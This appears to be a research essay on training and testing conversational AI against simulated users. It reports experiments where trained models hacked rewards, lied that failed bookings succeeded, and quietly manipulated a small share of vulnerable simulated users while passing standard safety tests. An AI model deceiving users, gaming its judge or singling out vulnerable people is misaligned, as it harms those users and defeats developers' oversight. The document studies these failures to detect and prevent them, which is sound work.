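*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the general behaviour of simulated and real users, with the difference between two sets of real users as a useful baseline. The researchers had a model describe how the user behaved in each of thousands of conversations, grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters, and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the clusters. On a scale where 0 means identical, the two sets of real users differed by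 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best of 24 simulators on each task differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, roughly nine and twenty times as much. The best on writing, UserLM-8b, had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test data.

Their method also separates behaviours that simulators miss from those they invent. If P(c) is the share of real users in cluster c and Q(c) is the share of simulated users, the measure of missed behaviour is

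Σ P(c) × log( P(c) / Q(c) )

The measure of missed behaviour grows when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do. Swapping P and Q measures invented behaviour, which is common in simulated users but rare in real ones. Missed behaviour is probably worse when training against manipulation, because the assistant never encounters the users it would have harmed. Combining simulators that behave differently is an easy improvement, and it brought the mixture closer to real users than either simulator alone. But a reaction that one user in a thousand has hardly affects the sum, so a developer has to test for it separately.

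The acceptance test also needs testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulated users ten flaws, such as approving faulty work or favouring one assistant. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six of the flaws, and all three missed the favouritism. Their combined scores were even higher for the users who approved faulty work. The researchers' own checks caught all ten flaws, but the researchers had also designed those flaws.

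A developer training against manipulation could do the same with three faulty versions of the simulated woman. One never changes her mind, one accepts whatever the assistant suggests, and one grows more suspicious of her sister no matter what the assistant says. A test that passes any of them isn't good enough. The third would look realistic in a transcript, since people do talk themselves into grudges, and only comparing how she responds to different assistants would reveal the fault.

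The developer should also use different people for building the simulator and for testing it, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes during training. An assistant that learns a new way of agreeing with the woman will produce conversations unlike any in the human data, so the developer should repeat the test with real people using the newly trained assistant.

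## How models learn to exploit simulated users, and how to catch it

A simulator can pass an acceptance test and still mislead training. Wang and colleagues bound the difference between a fixed policy's real and simulated total rewards. The bound has the same form as their bound for training on fixed conversation histories, but replaces ε_t with δ_t, the difference between how a real user and the simulator would respond at turn t, given the same history and reply.

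If δ is 0.01 at every turn and no reward is negative, the gap over sixty turns could reach 30% of the largest possible total. But each δ is an average over the conversations a particular policy has, and the policy changes during training. Training favours any change that raises the simulated reward, including changes that lead to conversations the simulator gets wrong.

An assistant can earn reward it doesn't deserve in three ways:

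- It can exploit a quirk of the simulator. Suppose the model playing the woman has instructions that say her sister forgot to send the invitation. The assistant might learn a question that makes this model reveal the fact. A real woman doesn't know it, so the trick is useless with her. The training is wasted, but it manipulates nobody.
- It can exploit an error of the judge that scores the conversation. If the judge gives high scores to replies that restate the user's feelings at length, the assistant will do this with everyone. Real users get worse replies, though often they are only tedious.
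- It can exploit a weakness that real people share, such as enjoying being told that they see through others. This still works after release, so training has produced a model that manipulates people.

### Quirks of the simulator

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer-service tasks, such as booking business travel, using tools that read and change a database. The reward depended on the state of the database, not on the simulated customer's opinion of the agent.

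DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in two training runs that differed in its temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. A model picks each token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. If one of two candidate tokens scores a point higher, the model picks it 73% of the time at T = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at T = 0.1. At 0.1, the customer therefore responds to the same conversation in almost the same words every time.

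The agent trained with this predictable customer earned more reward, and sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its scores stayed high. The agent trained at a temperature of 1 earned less reward in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

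Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. They don't identify any such phrasing, so the agent may instead have become too specialised. Either way, a developer who relied on the training reward would have picked the worse agent.

Wang and colleagues report a case in which training with an unrealistic simulator seems to have left the assistant worse than before. They trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to edit documents and tutor in mathematics, rewarding it for the final result. They found that simulators based on prompts alone tended to accept wrong answers or give away the right one. BLEU, in the table below, measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

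| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On fixed conversation histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| With a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With a fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The drop in editing far exceeds the variation between the three runs, while the fine-tuned simulator's 2.2-point advantage in mathematics does not. The drop could be due to exploitation, or to a simulator that gave useless feedback. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned simulator as calibrated to human behaviour, although they calibrated it on conversations in which a larger Qwen model played the user. The experiment shows that one simulator trained a better assistant than another, but it doesn't test whether human data would prevent exploitation.

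Some assistants trained in simulation also do well with other users. *UserRL* (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a larger Qwen3 model as the user. The trained models' skills carried over when GPT-4o played the user, and they could do even better with real people, who offered helpful guidance. These tests measured success at tasks, so they wouldn't reveal manipulation.

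### Errors of the judge

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. To check whether the replies were really improving, they used MindEval, a separate test in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

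The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a similar experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy on whole conversations with a simulated patient, using up to four replies per conversation and rewarding the average score. A reward model given the earlier replies could penalize repetition, such as a fourth reply in a row that begins with "Okay". Even so, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The policy also used some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once or making the patient choose between options.

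In the single-turn run, the counsellor used a trick that is close to manipulation, telling patients they had reached an important insight before they had said anything of the kind. A patient who hears that she has "noticed something important" about her sister may well believe it, so the same behaviour can exploit both a judge and a person.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the known tricks to the original set of roughly 30,000. When they trained the policy again, it exploited the new reward model too, mostly with new tricks. The old and new reward models had accuracies of 78.5% and 78.6% on test comparisons, so this measure evidently doesn't show how well a reward model resists exploitation by a policy trained against it.

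Training a simulator on a judge's scores can also make it less realistic. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. When a judge rewarded lines that resembled the real ones, the judge's scores rose steadily, but the model's average log-probability for the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 if the model reasoned before answering. In a blind comparison, the two human annotators never preferred this model's lines to the real ones. A version trained directly to make the real lines more probable reached −1.72, and the annotators preferred its lines 47% of the time.

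The judge-trained lines were wordy and overly accommodating. Training a simulated woman this way could make her too agreeable, and an assistant could then learn to exploit that.

### Weaknesses that people share

In 2024, Williams and colleagues ran the founding experiment on manipulation learned from simulated feedback. In each round, Llama-3-8B talked to simulated users, a language model supplied the users' ratings, and training reinforced conversations with very high ratings and discouraged those with very low ones. The model had safety training and rarely behaved badly at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

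Besides encouraging drug use and leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, the model learned to lie. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

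In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users exploitable. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. When 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that the exploitable users were gullible.

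The rarity of exploitable users gives little protection, because it only reduces the number of examples the model can learn from. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy for one kind of user doesn't depend on how common that kind is, as long as the model can recognise them. Exploiting 2% of users raises the reward from those users without lowering the reward from the other 98%.

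Williams and colleagues built the weakness into the simulated users, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist. They accept that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. Evidence from real people supports them. In a study by Liang and colleagues, for instance, shoppers at first rated a misleading assistant as highly as an honest one. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions.

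The experiment's conversations lasted only one or two turns, so it does not show manipulation building up slowly. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training, so the result isn't good evidence that longer conversations are safe.

The basic result also held for Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn run used a much newer model and longer conversations, but its reward came from a reward model rather than users' approval, so it doesn't show whether newer models would also learn to single out exploitable users.

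### How to tell them apart

A developer can distinguish the three kinds of exploitation by testing copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

1. Score each copy with the simulator and judge used in training.
2. Run new conversations with simulators built from other models, keeping the same judge.
3. Give the saved conversations to other judges. This is cheap because it needs no new conversations.
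4. Measure an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether the woman's belief about her sister has moved towards the truth. Start with simulated users whose family history the developer has specified.
5. Test the copies that pass with people, recording both their ratings and the independent outcome. The topic should be low-stakes, since a copy that passes in simulation could still manipulate people.

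The table shows typical patterns, with invented numbers for the change in each score since training began.

| What training has found | Training simulator and judge | Other simulators | Other judges | Real users' ratings | Outcome for real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real improvement | +20 | +16 | +17 | +10 | +8 |
| A quirk of the simulator | +20 | −2 | +17 | 0 | 0 |
| An error of the judge | +20 | +18 | −4 | −3 | −5 |
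| A weakness people share | +20 | +15 | +16 | +12 | −10 |

A real improvement and a shared weakness differ only in the last column, the outcome measure. Both would pass an A/B test based on ratings, so a developer who skips the outcome measure could release a manipulative model that passed every other check.

Real results can be harder to interpret than these. Simulators built from different models may share a quirk, since most are too agreeable, and a model that exploits it will then score well with all of them and worse only with people. It is more dangerous if the other simulators lack a weakness that real people have, because the score then drops with those simulators and the developer may dismiss a manipulative trick as a harmless quirk.

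The developer should compare an agent's scores with each simulator as well as the gap between them, because the gap can shrink just because the agent does worse with the easier simulator. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with "weak" simulated users, who don't tell the agent everything it needs. On one benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way had a smaller drop in score when its users went from strong to weak, but only because it scored lower with strong users to begin with.

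Averages can also hide targeting. Suppose a model lowers the outcome by 10 points for 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.2 points. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting that fall with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 39,000 people per group. Detecting the 10-point fall among the exploitable users alone takes about 16 per group. This is a strong reason to report results separately for different kinds of user, and to simulate vulnerable users deliberately.

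Standard safety tests can miss models that exploit users. Williams and colleagues' most harmful models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference in scores disappeared when only 2% of users were exploitable. Reading the models' reasoning might not have exposed the problem either, because it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

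*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which examines models that game simulated rule systems, tries an easier check for whether a model has learned a simulator's quirks. The researchers took 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, one that had scored well and one that hadn't, and asked the model which the scoring system would score higher. The model couldn't reliably tell, which the researchers take as evidence that it hadn't merely learned what the simulator rewards. I give this little weight, because training can reinforce a trick that a model can't recognise when asked.

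### Which countermeasures help

Varied simulators mainly help prevent a model from learning to exploit one simulator's quirks, as the LOGIGEN experiment suggests. But a higher temperature mostly varies what the same simulated customer says without adding customers with different beliefs or habits, so Zeng and colleagues also recommend using several underlying models, different personas and users who interrupt. Variety doesn't remove a weakness that all the simulated users share with people, and calibration can even make such a weakness easier for the model to learn to exploit.

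Baldo and colleagues' remedy for judge errors is a list of penalties that changes during training. Every five steps, a larger language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for a trick that the reward model seems to favour. If it finds one, it adds a description to the list. A judge checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties the reply triggers)

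where r_RM is the reward model's score. With this method, the counselling model ended at 3.80 on MindEval instead of 3.37. The language model that found the tricks also played the patients and rated the conversations, but two other judges rated the same conversations and found similar or larger advantages. The researchers report no test with real patients.

The method would need changes to catch cumulative manipulation. Its instructions require that a judge be able to spot each flaw in a single reply, so the list can't include a flaw like agreeing with a user on 44 evenings when agreement was justified on only 30. The multi-turn version applies each penalty at most once per conversation, so four slanted replies receive the same penalty as one.

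The method would also often miss rare targets. It draws the 32 replies from 16 prompts and adds a penalty only if it finds evidence for at least two of those prompts. If 2% of prompts came from exploitable users, only about 4% of 16-prompt sets would include at least two such prompts.

Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. The second remedy mixed in ordinary safety data. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Countermeasures like these can therefore make a manipulative model harder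 to detect.

Limits on drift from the starting model restrain rare behaviours more than common ones. In the earlier example, a slant rose from 50% of replies to 73% despite the limit. With the same numbers, a behaviour that starts in 1% of replies would rise only to 2.7%. The limit therefore restrains blatant manipulation, which a safety-trained model rarely shows at first, much more than a mild tendency to take the woman's side.

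A developer who monitors only the average drift could also miss targeting. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one and averages it over the new model's replies. If the share of replies to exploitable users that encourage harm rises from 1% to 90%, the divergence for those users is about 3.8. If they make up 2% of users and nothing changes for the others, the average across all users is about 0.08.

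Early stopping takes little effort and can recover much of the performance lost to judge errors during training. Without penalties, Baldo and colleagues' counselling model averaged 3.39 on MindEval late in training, compared with 3.69 at its best. With penalties, the late average was 3.84, so stopping at the best point would have closed about two thirds of the gap between the two late averages. This estimate is somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the best point using the same test that scored it.

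Stopping training early also requires an independent measure of when to stop. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward, as a company might, and it was harmful. For cumulative influence, the measure would have to cover something like sixty simulated evenings for every saved copy of the model, which takes a lot of compute.

The most direct way to keep a model from exploiting people's approval is not to reward the model for that approval. Researchers are still experimenting with such rewards. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, trains assistants on either the simulated user's own ratings or an outside judge's scores, then tests them against a separate checklist. An outside judge can't be won over in quite the same way as a user, but it can still make the errors that Baldo and colleagues found.

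A factual check is harder to exploit. In the booking setting, a database check like LOGIGEN's would not reward the assistant for lying about the booking. But it would not reward an honest assistant either, because the booking tool failed, so training would also have to reward telling the user about the error.

LOGIGEN's results suggest that an agent can exploit a simulator's quirks even when its reward comes from a factual check, because it still has to get information from the simulated customer. The sister example has the same problem. The reward may depend on how close the woman's confidence is to the truth, but the model playing her still reports that confidence. If a stock phrase such as "there are two sides to this" made that model report a low number in every family where the sister meant no harm, the assistant would learn to use the phrase, whether or not it would change a real woman's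 mind.

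## Training with vulnerable and changing simulated users

Training can teach a model to exploit 2% of its simulated users while it treats everyone else well, and average scores barely show the damage. One response is to deliberately include vulnerable users in the simulation, let the assistant's replies change them over many sessions, and reward the assistant based on how they end up. The developer then has to choose what to track about each user, write a rule for how replies change it, and fit the rule to data from real people. The developer also has to decide how many vulnerable users to include and find a reward that doesn't depend on the approval of users the assistant has changed.

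### What to track

Existing simulators track other things than the two numbers in the sister example, and they differ in how much an assistant can change.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a written record, which a language model updates before every message. One slow-changing part covers the user's values, circumstances and attitude to the assistant. Other parts cover passing moods, unresolved goals and the history of the user's trust. Each update takes the assistant's last reply into account, so replies can change the simulated user. The researchers describe the entries as control variables for the simulator, not measurements of a real person's mind.

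*SimAI* (Li, Narang et al., 2026) represents a user as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, in which one item can cause, trigger or reinforce another. For example, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes them more anxious. The researchers started from 516 published psychotherapy cases. They trained one model to build a network from a description of a person and another to talk as that person, and they rewarded the second model when the first could reconstruct the network from the conversation. Hidden links can become active during a conversation, so a user may open up as trust grows, but the network stays the same. SimAI can therefore show how an existing vulnerability affects a conversation, but not how two months of flattery might create a new one.

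*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) simulates shoppers who start with few preferences and form more as they learn. A question is enough to bring out a preference about price, but other features require examples or an explanation. In a check with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

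This is a good model of helpful influence, since the woman may not know what she wants from her sister until someone asks. However, each simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and every preference the shopper forms matches it, so an assistant can't talk the shopper into wanting the wrong thing. Preferences also never change once formed. A simulator for cumulative manipulation has to let users form preferences that are wrong for them and change the ones they already have.

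### A rule for how replies change the user

If a simulator learns to play a user who grows suspicious of her sister by imitating such users in old conversations, it tends to make her suspicious whatever the new assistant does. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Controllable User Simulation*. A label such as "grows suspicious" describes how a conversation ended, and the ending depended partly on the assistant in the logs. Training with this simulator would penalise fair and slanted assistants about equally, so the model would learn nothing useful from the penalty.

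They call this look-ahead bias and illustrate it with a shop. Customers buy one item 80% of the time when an agent recommends it and another item 20% of the time. If the old agent recommended each item equally often, half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. A new agent that always recommends the better item should succeed 80% of the time, but a simulator that relies on the labels still gives a 50% success rate.

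Their remedy is to fix two things before the conversation starts, the user's initial state z₀ and a profile c that describes how she reacts. The simulator then updates her state and writes her message at each turn:

z_t ~ P_dyn(· | h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, c)

u_t ~ P_resp(· | h_{t−1}, z_t)

Here h is the conversation so far, z is her state and u is her message. The profile might specify that long-winded replies quickly use up her patience, but not that she ends up frustrated. The researchers tested this with four shopping assistants, using 500 simulated conversations for each. The table shows the share of conversations in which users became frustrated.

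| Assistant | Real users | Simulator given the label "ends frustrated" | Profile with average patience | Profile with low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Very terse | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Distracted enthusiast | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Validating listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The labelled simulator can't distinguish the assistants. The average-patience profile produces figures close to the real ones, though slightly high each time. There is no human figure to compare with the low-patience profile. The choice of outcome also matters, because the validating listener frustrates the fewest people, so rewarding low frustration would favour an assistant that validates the woman's suspicions.

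Look-ahead bias also makes long simulations less reliable. Tennenholtz and colleagues measured the variance in the total length of users' messages, using assistants that weren't in the simulator's training data. With the labelled simulator, the variance was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six turns or more. With a state updated at each turn, it was 1.1 and 1.4 times the human figure, respectively. Their proof that a starting state and a profile remove the bias assumes that the simulator follows the true rule, so a wrong rule will still give wrong results.

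For the sister example, a simple rule with illustrative numbers could be

x_{t+1} = x_t + k s_t − 0.01 n (x_t − 30)

where x_t is the woman's confidence at the start of evening t, s_t is the slant of that evening's replies from 0 to 10, k is how far each point of slant moves her, and n is the number of people she consults. The last term means that other people pull her back towards 30, the level the evidence supports. Suppose k is one sixth and the slant is 3 every evening. A woman who consults four people reaches 41 after sixty evenings, while one who consults a single person reaches 53. If the conversations went on indefinitely, they would approach 42.5 and 80.

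The second woman is more vulnerable, even without a diagnosis, because she has fewer people to correct her. A higher k would model a different kind of vulnerability. If slanted replies also lead her to consult fewer people, the influence compounds. A language model can still write her messages, but the rule sets her beliefs, so her confidence doesn't drift on its own. The weak point is the judge that scores the slant, because the assistant could learn wording that the judge mis-scores.

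### Fitting the rule to real people

Chat logs can supply some of the numbers for simulated users. Mehta and colleagues estimated the chatbot's average influence on the user (1.25 in log-odds) and how much it varies between people (a standard deviation of 0.62). At full strength, one endorsement from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion by about 3.5 for the average person and 6.5 for someone one standard deviation above. A developer could use that spread to create users who differ in susceptibility, but the researchers advise caution about it because the data cover only 19 people. They plan to release the sequence of labels without the text, which would let others test different rules.

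Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, fitted a simulator partly to published figures. Their simulated users move through five stages, from practical use of a chatbot to replacing human relationships with it. A reply that encourages companionship makes a user 7.4 times as likely to move to the next stage as a neutral reply does. They took this figure from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*. They based the chance of moving back a stage after a neutral reply, one in eight, on Mehta and colleagues' estimates. They found no published figure for the chance of moving forward after a neutral reply, so they chose 6%. Three user profiles scale these chances up or down.

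Trial results suggest that this simulator exaggerates the harm to ordinary users. When the assistant always encourages companionship, 99.8% of simulated users reach the last stage, replacing human relationships, within 30 turns. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, warm models had no discernible effect on people's social health. The two measures differ, but the simulator's result can't describe ordinary users. The simulator probably exaggerates because its figures come from the logs of people who reported harm, and it applies them to everybody. It would be better to fit simulated ordinary users to trial results and use the logs only for a vulnerable minority.

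### How many vulnerable users to include

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warm style that always agrees is worth +0.3 to 98% of users and −10 to the other 2%, while a plainer style is worth 0 to everyone. If the simulation has the same proportions as the real population, the warm style averages

0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.09

and training adopts it. If 10% of the simulated users are vulnerable, it averages

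0.90 × 0.3 − 0.10 × 10 = −0.73

and training drops it. The result switches when vulnerable users make up about 2.9% of the simulation.

Raising the share of vulnerable users from 2% to 10% has the same effect as keeping the true proportions and counting each vulnerable user about 5.4 times. A developer who wants more vulnerable users only so that the model has enough examples to learn from can include 10% but multiply their rewards by 0.2 and everyone else's by 1.09. This restores the average of +0.09, and training adopts the warm style again. Developers should therefore report the share of vulnerable users and the weight on their rewards separately, so that others can see how much extra protection the training gives these users.

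Reported harm also depends on the mix of user profiles. Picano and Niyato simulated an assistant meant to resemble deployed ones. It brought 67.7% of users to the worst stage when low, medium and high susceptibility were equally common, but 54.5% when 60% of users had low susceptibility, 30% medium and 10% high.

An alternative to averaging is to limit harm for each kind of user. Picano and Niyato's planner allows a reply only if some sequence of later replies would keep the risk of reaching the worst stage below a limit, such as 5%. This has to hold for three slightly different models of how that user might respond. Benefits to most users then can't compensate for a risk above the limit. However, the planner receives each user's profile in advance, while a real assistant would have to infer it.

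### Recognising vulnerable users

A policy that used the warm style with the 98% and the plain style with the 2% would average +0.29, better than using either style with everyone. In practice it would make mistakes. If it recognises a share h of vulnerable users and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the average is

0.294 × (1 − f) − 0.2 × (1 − h)

With h at 80% and f at 10%, this is +0.22. One in five vulnerable users still loses 10 points, and about six out of seven flagged users aren't vulnerable, because ordinary users far outnumber vulnerable ones.

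A style that suits everyone reasonably well could score nearly as high without the model having to identify which users are vulnerable. If it were worth +0.2 to most users and 0 to vulnerable ones, it would average about +0.20. In the sister example, the model might sympathise with the woman about the unanswered message and then ask what else could explain it.

A manipulative model also needs to recognise vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' model did. The reward determines whether a model then exploits them or gives them safer replies.

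Mind2Dialogue teaches models to respond to beliefs and goals that users haven't stated. Its training raised one model's score from 31% to 44% on a test of inferring a character's beliefs from what the character has seen. This skill could help an assistant notice that the woman is becoming isolated, or find the flattery she is most likely to accept.

Refusing to teach a model to recognize vulnerable users would give limited protection, because Williams and colleagues' model learned to do it from feedback alone. A more serious risk may be that someone later takes a protective model that is already good at identifying lonely people and retrains it to increase engagement. Developers can check for this after every round of training by testing the model on pairs of simulated users who differ only in vulnerability. The vulnerable user in each pair should get safer replies, not more flattering ones,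 and should end up no worse off than they would with a fair assistant.

### Rewards and results so far

To set the reward, a developer can again compare the simulated woman's state with the state she reaches after talking to a fair assistant. This doesn't settle whose preferences count after a change, but it keeps her growing fondness for flattery out of the reward.

Mind2Dialogue trains a smaller model to imitate replies instead of rewarding it for outcomes. An assistant that can see the hidden record writes the replies, but the smaller model doesn't see the record. Trained models were better at following preferences that users had expressed earlier in a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B's score on writing such replies rose from 23% to 57%. But the training doesn't check whether the replies left the simulated users better off, and following preferences closely could make an assistant side with the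 woman even more.

Picano and Niyato trained a small planning network that chooses among five reply strategies, from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people. A language model, which they didn't train, then writes the reply. The planner's reward combines a fixed score for each strategy with the simulated chance of avoiding harm, and doesn't include the user's approval. With the three user profiles equally common, 2.7% of simulated users reached the worst stage with the planner, compared with 3.3% with a simple filter that took the earlier conversation into account. When protective replies were made less effective, the filter's rate rose to 17.8%, while the planner's stayed at 2.7%. Planning ahead therefore seems most useful when harm is hard to reverse, though they trained and tested the planner in the same simulator.

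No published experiment seems to have trained a model with vulnerable simulated users to prevent manipulation and then tested it on real users. The closest is probably *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), which used multi-turn reinforcement learning with simulated psychiatric patients to train a Gemini model to conduct first interviews. A language model supplied the reward by grading each conversation against a clinical rubric that covered diagnosis, communication and safety.

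In the test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair using the trained model and the other using the original. They revealed important facts only if the model built rapport and asked the right questions. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, scored the trained model higher in 76.7% of the pairs. In separate simulated tests designed to provoke failures, the trained model underestimated the urgency of acute risks 12.9% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the original.

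This is encouraging evidence that training on simulated patients can carry over to conversations with people. However, the patients were played by psychiatrists, each conversation was a single session, and the researchers weren't trying to reduce manipulation. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original. Thorough questioning may be right for a psychiatric interview, but in a companion app the extra turns would look like higher engagement.

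| Design | What can change in the user | Use so far | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimAI | Which parts of a fixed network are active | Testing three chatbots with 42 simulated users | 30 professionals and trainees rated the simulated patients |
| Controllable User Simulation | Mood and patience | Testing assistants | Recorded conversations for comparison |
| Beyond expert users | Which preferences the shopper has formed | Testing five models | 25 people checked the model of shoppers |
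| Mind2Dialogue | Beliefs, goals, mood and trust | Training by imitation, then benchmarks | Annotators checked the training data |
| Shielded trajectory sampling | Stage of attachment to the chatbot | Training a small planner | None tested the planner |
| Psychiatric intake | How much the patient discloses | Training by multi-turn reinforcement learning | Psychiatrists played patients in the test |

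### Caricatures of mental illness

A language model told to play a vulnerable person may produce a stereotype. Tennenholtz and colleagues found evidence of this when they described the thinking style of real users and had a judge rate, from 0 to 1, how well messages matched the descriptions. Real users scored 0.72, while simulators prompted with the same descriptions scored 0.90. An assistant trained with such simulators might learn to protect someone who mentions her loneliness in every message but fail to notice that a woman who talks only about her sister is lonely too.

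SimAI's users appear more convincing. The professionals and trainees interviewed them for 15 minutes each and rated their authenticity at 4.6 out of 5. One praised the short, exhausted answers of a severely depressed patient. But Li and colleagues point out that seeming realistic doesn't show that the networks match what drives real patients. GPT-5 produced the networks used as training examples, and a smaller version of it judged whether their links were plausible, so the networks may partly reflect a language model's idea of mental illness.

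The best reply to this objection is to define vulnerability by how people respond, such as how far flattery moves them or how quickly they recover, and to vary how openly the simulated users show it. Some vulnerable simulated users should write exactly like everyone else.

### Too little data on change over months

Short experiments can measure how far one slanted reply moves people, but they are little use for measuring how quickly people recover. Under the rule above, five evenings raise the confidence of the woman with four confidants by 2.3 points and the confidence of the woman with one confidant by 2.5. After sixty evenings, the increases are 11.4 and 22.6. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with the usual 80% power would need about 77,000 people per group to distinguish the two recovery rates after five evenings, but only 13 after sixty. But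 it would be unethical to slant an assistant against people's relatives for two months, and the existing month-long trials didn't measure beliefs about family.

A developer who doesn't know how fast users recover can train across a range of possible recovery rates and require acceptable results at each. Picano and Niyato do something similar by varying their parameters by up to 25% either way. That range is narrow given how little is known, since in the example above one woman recovers four times as fast as the other. A wider range protects against more mistakes but also makes the assistant more cautious with everyone. Both Li and colleagues and Picano and Niyato say their simulators still need to be checked against data that follows people over time.

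### Paternalism towards everyone else

In Picano and Niyato's main simulation, always choosing the safest reply prevented all harm but cut average helpfulness to about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for the planner. They set the helpfulness scores themselves, with 1.00 for encouraging companionship and 0.25 for directing the user towards other people, so the result only illustrates the trade-off. Always choosing the safest reply could still make a real assistant less helpful, because most people who complain about a sister don't need protection, and many would resent an assistant that kept suggesting they talk to someone else.

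The objection is strong against refusals and lectures, particularly if most of the people who receive them were flagged by mistake. It is much weaker against a question about why the sister might not have replied, which a good friend might also ask. A developer can also set a limit in advance on how much worse off ordinary users may be, report results for those users separately, and reject a model that exceeds the limit.

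### Privacy across sessions

An assistant needs some record of earlier conversations to notice a change over sixty evenings. In the sister example, it already remembers them, including what the woman said about relatives who never agreed to be discussed. Protecting her could add a more sensitive record, a judgement about how vulnerable she is. Picano and Niyato's planner keeps only a profile of each user and probabilities for the user's current stage, much less than a transcript. But even a single number indicating that she is probably replacing her friends with a chatbot could harm her if an employer or insurer saw it.

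Training can use simulated people. Mind2Dialogue's trained models are never given the hidden record, so using them doesn't require anyone to keep one. Wang and colleagues add that future work with real conversations should protect privacy and let users decide whether developers train on their data. Before storing judgements about vulnerability, a developer could run the same sixty simulated evenings with and without those judgements. If the woman's confidence rises no faster without them, the assistant doesn't need to store them.
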